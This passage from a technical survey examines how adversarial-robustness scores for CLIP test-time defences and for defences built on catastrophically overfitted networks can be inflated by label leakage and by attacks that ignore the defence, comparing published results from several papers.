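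Whether a network can collapse without reading labels is harder to settle. The best candidate comes from attacks that may change only a limited number of pixels, but by any amount. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l₀ Bounded Perturbations*, found that one-step training collapses in this setting too, and that remedies developed for other kinds of perturbation do not prevent it properly. They attribute the collapse to the attack choosing the wrong pixels. This explanation does not involve the label, but the choice of pixels could still depend on it, as the signs do in FGSM. A collapsed network whose random-label accuracy stayed at chance would be a clear example. The 40% that He and colleagues measured at ε = 8 is only partway down to chance.

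## Test-time defences that score higher on attacked images than on clean ones

In the cases described so far, the classifier itself learned to exploit the perturbation, usually during adversarial training. Labels can also leak in a model that has never trained on attacked images, if a defence corrects its inputs or internal features at test time. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several such defences for OpenAI's CLIP model.

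CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called its feature, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image–text pairs so that an image and its caption get similar features. To classify a photograph, the user writes one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the sentence whose feature has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. This also works for classes CLIP wasn't trained on.

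CLIP is very easy to attack. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, measured 66.5% clean accuracy over 12 datasets and 0.07% under ten-step PGD at ε = 4. Adversarial training helps little. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, tested three adversarially trained versions on 13 datasets, and the best kept 9.9% accuracy under the same kind of attack but lost almost 25 points of clean accuracy. Many researchers therefore prefer to leave the weights unchanged and repair each input as it arrives.

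### Moving a feature back

One family of defences relies on the fact that adversarial perturbations are fragile. Adding random noise to an attacked image partly undoes the attack, so the noisy copies tend to have features closer to where the clean image's feature was. AOM, a defence from 2025, averages the features of several noisy copies and moves the original feature f along the line towards that average:

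f_new = f + α · (f_avg − f)

With α = 1 the result is the average itself, and with α above 1 it goes past it. AOM uses α = 1.2.

Suppose a feature has only two numbers, its similarity to "cat" and its similarity to "dog". An attacked photograph of a cat has the feature (0.60, 0.80), and two noisy copies have (0.64, 0.77) and (0.72, 0.69).

| Feature | Cat | Dog | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
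| Attacked image | 0.60 | 0.80 | dog |
| Average of the noisy copies (α = 1) | 0.68 | 0.73 | dog |
| α = 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.72 | dog |
| α = 2 | 0.76 | 0.66 | cat |

The average alone does not restore the right answer here, because the noise undoes only part of the attack. Going past it does.

### ATAC and the true label

Su and Balogh's ATAC uses the image's mirror image and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees in each direction instead of noise. It compares each view's feature with the original's and corrects the image only if the five differences point in nearly the same direction, which they do for attacked images but not for clean ones. The printed formula moves the feature away from the views, which would strengthen the attack, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign. The step is large (α = 7), but its exact size hardly matters once α is above 3, probably because the defence rescales the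 feature afterwards, so the prediction depends mostly on the direction of the difference.

Under ten-step PGD with the true label at ε = 4, ATAC's accuracy was higher than both its own clean accuracy and the clean accuracy of undefended CLIP on all 13 datasets.

| Dataset | CLIP, clean | ATAC, clean | ATAC, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country211 (where was the photo taken?) | 15.25% | 16.45% | 65.55% |
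| FGVC Aircraft | 20.10% | 19.65% | 50.02% |
| DTD (textures) | 40.64% | 38.46% | 76.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.12% | 79.39% | 91.80% |
| Average of 13 datasets | 62.57% | 60.20% | 80.94% |

After the attack, ATAC correctly classified at least 59% of the Country211 images it had misclassified when clean. The attack did not improve the photographs, and neither CLIP nor ATAC had been trained on attacks.

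Su and Balogh write that scoring higher on attacked images than on clean ones is generally considered impossible, and they look for the cause in the attack. PGD raises the loss on the true class, so it moves the feature away from that class by the easiest route. ATAC estimates this displacement and reverses it, which moves the feature towards the true class.

The cat example shows how this can correct an image that CLIP got wrong. Suppose the clean feature was (0.69, 0.72), which CLIP already classifies as a dog. The attack uses the label "cat", so it pushes the feature away from "cat", to (0.60, 0.80). The correction with α = 2 moves it back to (0.76, 0.66), past its starting point and into the right class. A second photograph that started at (0.72, 0.69), which CLIP classifies correctly, could end up at the same two points, so the attacked feature alone is not enough to identify which photograph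 it came from.

To test the idea, Su and Balogh varied how much the attack depends on the label. They used six datasets, and ATAC's clean accuracy averages about 58% across them.

| Attack | CLIP | ATAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True label, ε = 4 | 0.03% | 81.36% |
| True label, ε = 127.5 | 0.00% | 88.74% |
| True label, stopped once CLIP is wrong | 0.03% | 54.13% |
| No label: move the feature as far as possible | 10.04% | 37.51% |
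| Towards a chosen wrong class | 0.21% | 35.44% |

The label-free attack is the most informative. Stopping an attack early also shrinks the displacement, which makes the attack harder for ATAC to detect, so the fall to 54.13% has two possible causes. The label-free attack produces large displacements, yet ATAC's accuracy still falls by 44 points. This isn't simply because the attack is stronger, since undefended CLIP is more accurate under it than under true-label PGD. At least 44% of the labels therefore leaked by the 2016 definition.

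The 88.74% score at ε = 127.5 would be enough on its own to show that the attack failed. An attack of that size can turn every photograph flat grey, so no classifier can withstand one that works.

When the attack uses less label information, average scores no longer exceed clean accuracy. Su and Balogh say the effect disappears completely, but on DTD accuracy was still 49.73% under the early-stopped attack, against 38.46% on clean images. They also argue that ATAC still matches or beats its rivals when the label is withheld, but the comparison is uneven because the rivals' scores come from the true-label attack.

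### Sorting the images by CLIP's clean answer

Malik and colleagues call the same artefact label leakage and measure it directly. When the defence classifies an attacked test image correctly, they count the result as robust if undefended CLIP classified the clean image correctly, and as leaked if it did not.

Unlike the 2016 definition, this needs no second attack, but it can only find leaks among images that the model gets wrong.

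They applied it to AOM and to Defend-CLIP, which uses the same correction but leaves an image alone if its response to noise looks normal. The 12 datasets contain 142,606 test images, and CLIP misclassifies about a third of them. At the worst settings, the correction turned roughly two-thirds of those wrong answers into right ones after an attack. When Malik and colleagues applied the correction to the same misclassified images without attacking them, almost none became right. So the correction cannot repair CLIP's mistakes by itself, and relies on information from the attack, which uses the label supplied by the evaluator.

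Strong corrections produce the familiar symptom of label leaking, higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. At α = 2.4, Defend-CLIP and AOM can reach 73.5% at ε = 1 and 85.3% at ε = 16 if the evaluator attacks every image, although CLIP's clean accuracy is 66.5%. Tuning α on this score would always select the largest value tried, because a stronger correction recovers the label better.

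At its published settings, all of Defend-CLIP's scores on attacked images were far below its clean accuracy. Attacking every image still inflated its score by 3.7 points at ε = 1, 4.5 at ε = 4, 2.3 at ε = 8 and 0.5 at ε = 16, but comparing attacked and clean scores would not have revealed this. Malik and colleagues do not give the corresponding figures for AOM, though the two defences leaked nearly the same number of images in their sweeps, except at ε = 1.

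They therefore attack only the images that CLIP classifies correctly and pass the rest through the defence unchanged. They retested the earlier defences this way along with their own, ReACT-CLIP, which chooses the amount of noise separately for each image. It measures how far the feature moves under weak noise and under stronger noise, and uses more noise in the correction if the stronger noise moves the feature much further.

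| Defence | Clean | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.52% | 3.40% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| AOM | 50.60% | 55.86% | 49.62% | 30.83% | 13.33% |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.70% | 47.42% | 46.85% | 28.14% | 10.64% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.92% | 59.83% |

Under the corrected protocol, AOM still scores 5 points higher at ε = 1 than on clean images, which is a warning sign. It corrects every image it receives, which spoils some clean ones, and the protocol caps its score at CLIP's clean accuracy rather than AOM's own.

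ReACT-CLIP's accuracy barely changes between ε = 1 and ε = 16, although a larger ε should help the attacker. On nine of the datasets, it scored 64.59% on clean images and 64.25% under a 100-step attack at ε = 16. An attack that can change every pixel value by up to 16 over 100 steps should lower accuracy by more than 0.34 points.

On images that CLIP gets right, the perturbation encodes only CLIP's own answer, as a predicted-label perturbation does, and a defence that reverses the displacement recovers that answer. The higher score is therefore not leakage as Malik and colleagues define it. It measures how well ReACT-CLIP can undo an attack aimed at CLIP without the defence.

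The protocol itself can also leak a little label information, at least in principle. If the evaluator attacks only the images that CLIP gets right, then the presence of an attack implies that CLIP's clean answer was correct. With two classes, a defence that could detect attacks perfectly would reach 100% by reversing CLIP's answer on every unattacked image, though none of these defences does this.

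### Why a multi-step attack leaks here

The attack on CLIP takes ten steps and still leaks the label, although Kurakin and colleagues saw no leaking with iterative attacks in 2016. Their ImageNet network had to find a pixel pattern common to many images. A correction step doesn't need one, because it measures the feature's displacement separately for each image by adding noise to the image or rotating it. However much the perturbations vary in pixel space, they all move the feature away from the true class.

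Adversarial training is unnecessary for the same reason. The 2016 network learned from millions of attacked images to extract information from the perturbation, while here a fixed formula does this. The finding that iterative attacks do not leak labels therefore applies to networks trained in a particular way, and evaluators cannot rely on it for defences that process the input.

The leak also depends on the kind of correction. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, a 2025 paper by Xing, Zhao and Sebe, introduced TTC, a PGD-style counterattack that pushes the feature away from its current position without aiming for a particular direction. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) tested TTC at ε = 4 with several attacks. TTC kept 2.7% accuracy under the ordinary attack on CLIP's image–text matching, 10.2% under a label-free attack and 25.4% under an attack towards a chosen class. This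 is the opposite of ATAC's pattern, so there is no sign of label leaking in TTC.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

Label leaking is one reason to distrust these scores. The other is that the evaluators compute the attack on undefended CLIP and turn on the defence afterwards. An attack computed without the true label can still have this second problem.

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) deliberately gives the attacker the model's weights and gradients but not the operations that the user adds at test time. Under those rules, TTC raised accuracy under attack at ε = 1 by an average of 36.5 points. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) defends the assumption as realistic, because anyone can download CLIP but may not know what a particular user has added. That is reasonable for some attackers, but the score then measures robustness only against attackers who do not know the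 defence, and a widely used defence will not stay unknown.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, dropped the assumption for nine earlier defences that optimise something while classifying. RobustBench excludes defences of this kind, so each needed its own attack. Where a step of the defence had no usable gradient, they ran it normally in the forward pass and treated it in the backward pass as if it had left the image unchanged. Where the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many runs. All nine proved less robust than their designers had reported. Five of them, tested on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, show the range:

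| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Same model without the defence | Cost per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOAP (self-supervised purification) | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Purification with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| AID-purifier | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal with a contrastive network | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |

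Four of the nine defences, including AID-purifier and the contrastive reversal, weakened an already robust model. The anti-adversary could not have helped, because it changes each image to make the model more confident in the answer it already gives. This leaves the answer unchanged and only flattens the loss that gradient attacks follow. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that relies only on the model's final answer, the defended and undefended models scored the same.

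AID-purifier shows that attacking only the undefended model can overstate a defence's robustness. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, the model alone scored 10.5% under attack. With the purifier, it scored 62.0% on perturbations computed without the purifier and 29.1% on perturbations computed against the whole system.

Croce and colleagues also found a fault that runs in the opposite direction from label leakage. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the model already misclassifies it or if the attack fails. An evaluator who transfers these outputs to a defended model is therefore testing it largely on clean images. One defence scored 60.9% this way and 52.2% when they transferred strong perturbations for every image. They advise evaluators to transfer unsuccessful perturbations too.

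This can be combined with Malik and colleagues' advice to leave misclassified images alone, although the two seem to conflict. The evaluator can attack every image as strongly as possible and apply RobustBench's stricter count to the defended model. Doing so would also have prevented AOM from scoring above its own clean accuracy.

AutoAttack's default probably explains another of ATAC's results. On the six datasets where ATAC scored 81.36% under PGD, it scored 60.23% under AutoAttack at the same ε, almost the same as CLIP's clean accuracy of 60.76%. If AutoAttack leaves the images CLIP misclassifies unperturbed, ATAC has no displacement to reverse on them.

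Su and Balogh tested ATAC against attacks that use its full procedure. Their "lure" attack pushes the five differences to agree, so that the correction switches on, and raises the loss of the corrected output. Their "avoid" attack is designed to keep the correction switched off while fooling CLIP itself. On another set of six datasets at ε = 4, accuracy fell from 76.67% to 7.21% under the lure attack and to 24.25% under the avoid attack. They describe the remaining accuracy as nontrivial robustness, and it is higher than TTC's under comparable attacks (1.28% and 2.78%). But both attacks took only ten steps, so 7.21% is an upper limit, and a longer attack might lower it.

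Malik and colleagues computed all four of their attacks, including AutoAttack, on undefended CLIP. ReACT-CLIP's score of roughly 60% is therefore comparable to ATAC's score before the lure, with the leak removed. It does not show how much of that score would remain if the whole system were attacked.

### Putting a collapsed network to use

Two papers from 2024 build a defence on a network that has undergone catastrophic overfitting. The idea is to keep the network's high clean accuracy and repair the attacked inputs.

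Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, add random noise of up to 16 to each pixel value of the input at test time. They had found that perturbations against a collapsed network act mainly through a few channels. When they switched those channels off, the network recognised many of the attacked images again. The noise is meant to disrupt the perturbation's effect on these channels while leaving the picture recognisable. They trained and attacked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16.

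| Network | Noise at test time | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collapsed, FGSM with random start | No | 70.97% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Collapsed, FGSM with random start | Yes | 85.75% | 46.55% | 26.89% |
| Collapsed, their own training method | Yes | 88.45% | 58.48% | 43.53% |
| Not collapsed, their own training method | Yes | 64.08% | 36.83% | 27.37% |

The evidence does not yet support their conclusion that catastrophic overfitting may not need solving. They describe no attack that averages its gradient over the noise, which is the standard way to attack a randomised defence and which cut the accuracy of the generative purifier above from 69.7% to 33.7%. Some of their attacks had also not converged. For a collapsed network trained at ε = 10, accuracy with noise was 58.45% after 10 PGD steps, 48.04% after 20 and 38.63% after 50.

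Their tests do not rule out a leak either. Every attacked score is below the clean one, so the obvious sign of a leak is missing, and the channel experiment suggests that the image remains readable under attack. But all the attacks use the true label, and He and colleagues showed that collapsed networks can follow the label used to build a perturbation. Zhao and colleagues also tried perturbations transferred from stable networks, which did little harm, but these were still built with the true label. Repeating the test with a label-free attack would remove that dependence.

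Tang and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Overfitting Does Matter*, propose TPAP, which purifies each input with FGSM. TPAP first trains a network with FGSM until the network collapses. At test time it moves every pixel by 8 in the direction that raises the loss on the network's predicted label, then classifies the result. If an attack has pushed the image into a wrong class, this step should push it out again. If the image is clean, the step amounts to an FGSM attack, which a collapsed network withstands.

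| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before purification | 86.33% | 94.41% | 0.18% |
| After purification | 86.25% | 61.41% | 79.06% |

The purification step uses only the predicted label, so any leak of the true label must come from the attack. The 94.41% in the first row is the usual sign that FGSM has failed against the collapsed network. Accuracy under FGSM drops after purification because the two steps add up to a perturbation larger than any in training.

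Tang and Zhang do not test whether the direction of the purifying step matters. A random change of the same size might undo much of the PGD perturbation, as the noise did for Zhao and colleagues.

Several of TPAP's scores under attack exceed its clean accuracy. A version combined with another training method scored 84.06% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 92.38% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Under attack, that network must have correctly classified at least 52% of the images it got wrong when they were clean. On CIFAR-100, a different network went from 48.11% on clean images to 55.25% under 20-step PGD. Label leakage is a plausible cause, since these attacks push misclassified images further from the true class and purification pushes them back. Purification could also turn some wrong answers right by scrambling them, and separating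 the two explanations would require a label-free attack.

The TPAP paper also computed its attacks on the network without the purification step. Its comparison with other methods lists SOAP at 51.42% accuracy under PGD, two years after Croce and colleagues had brought SOAP down to 3.7%.
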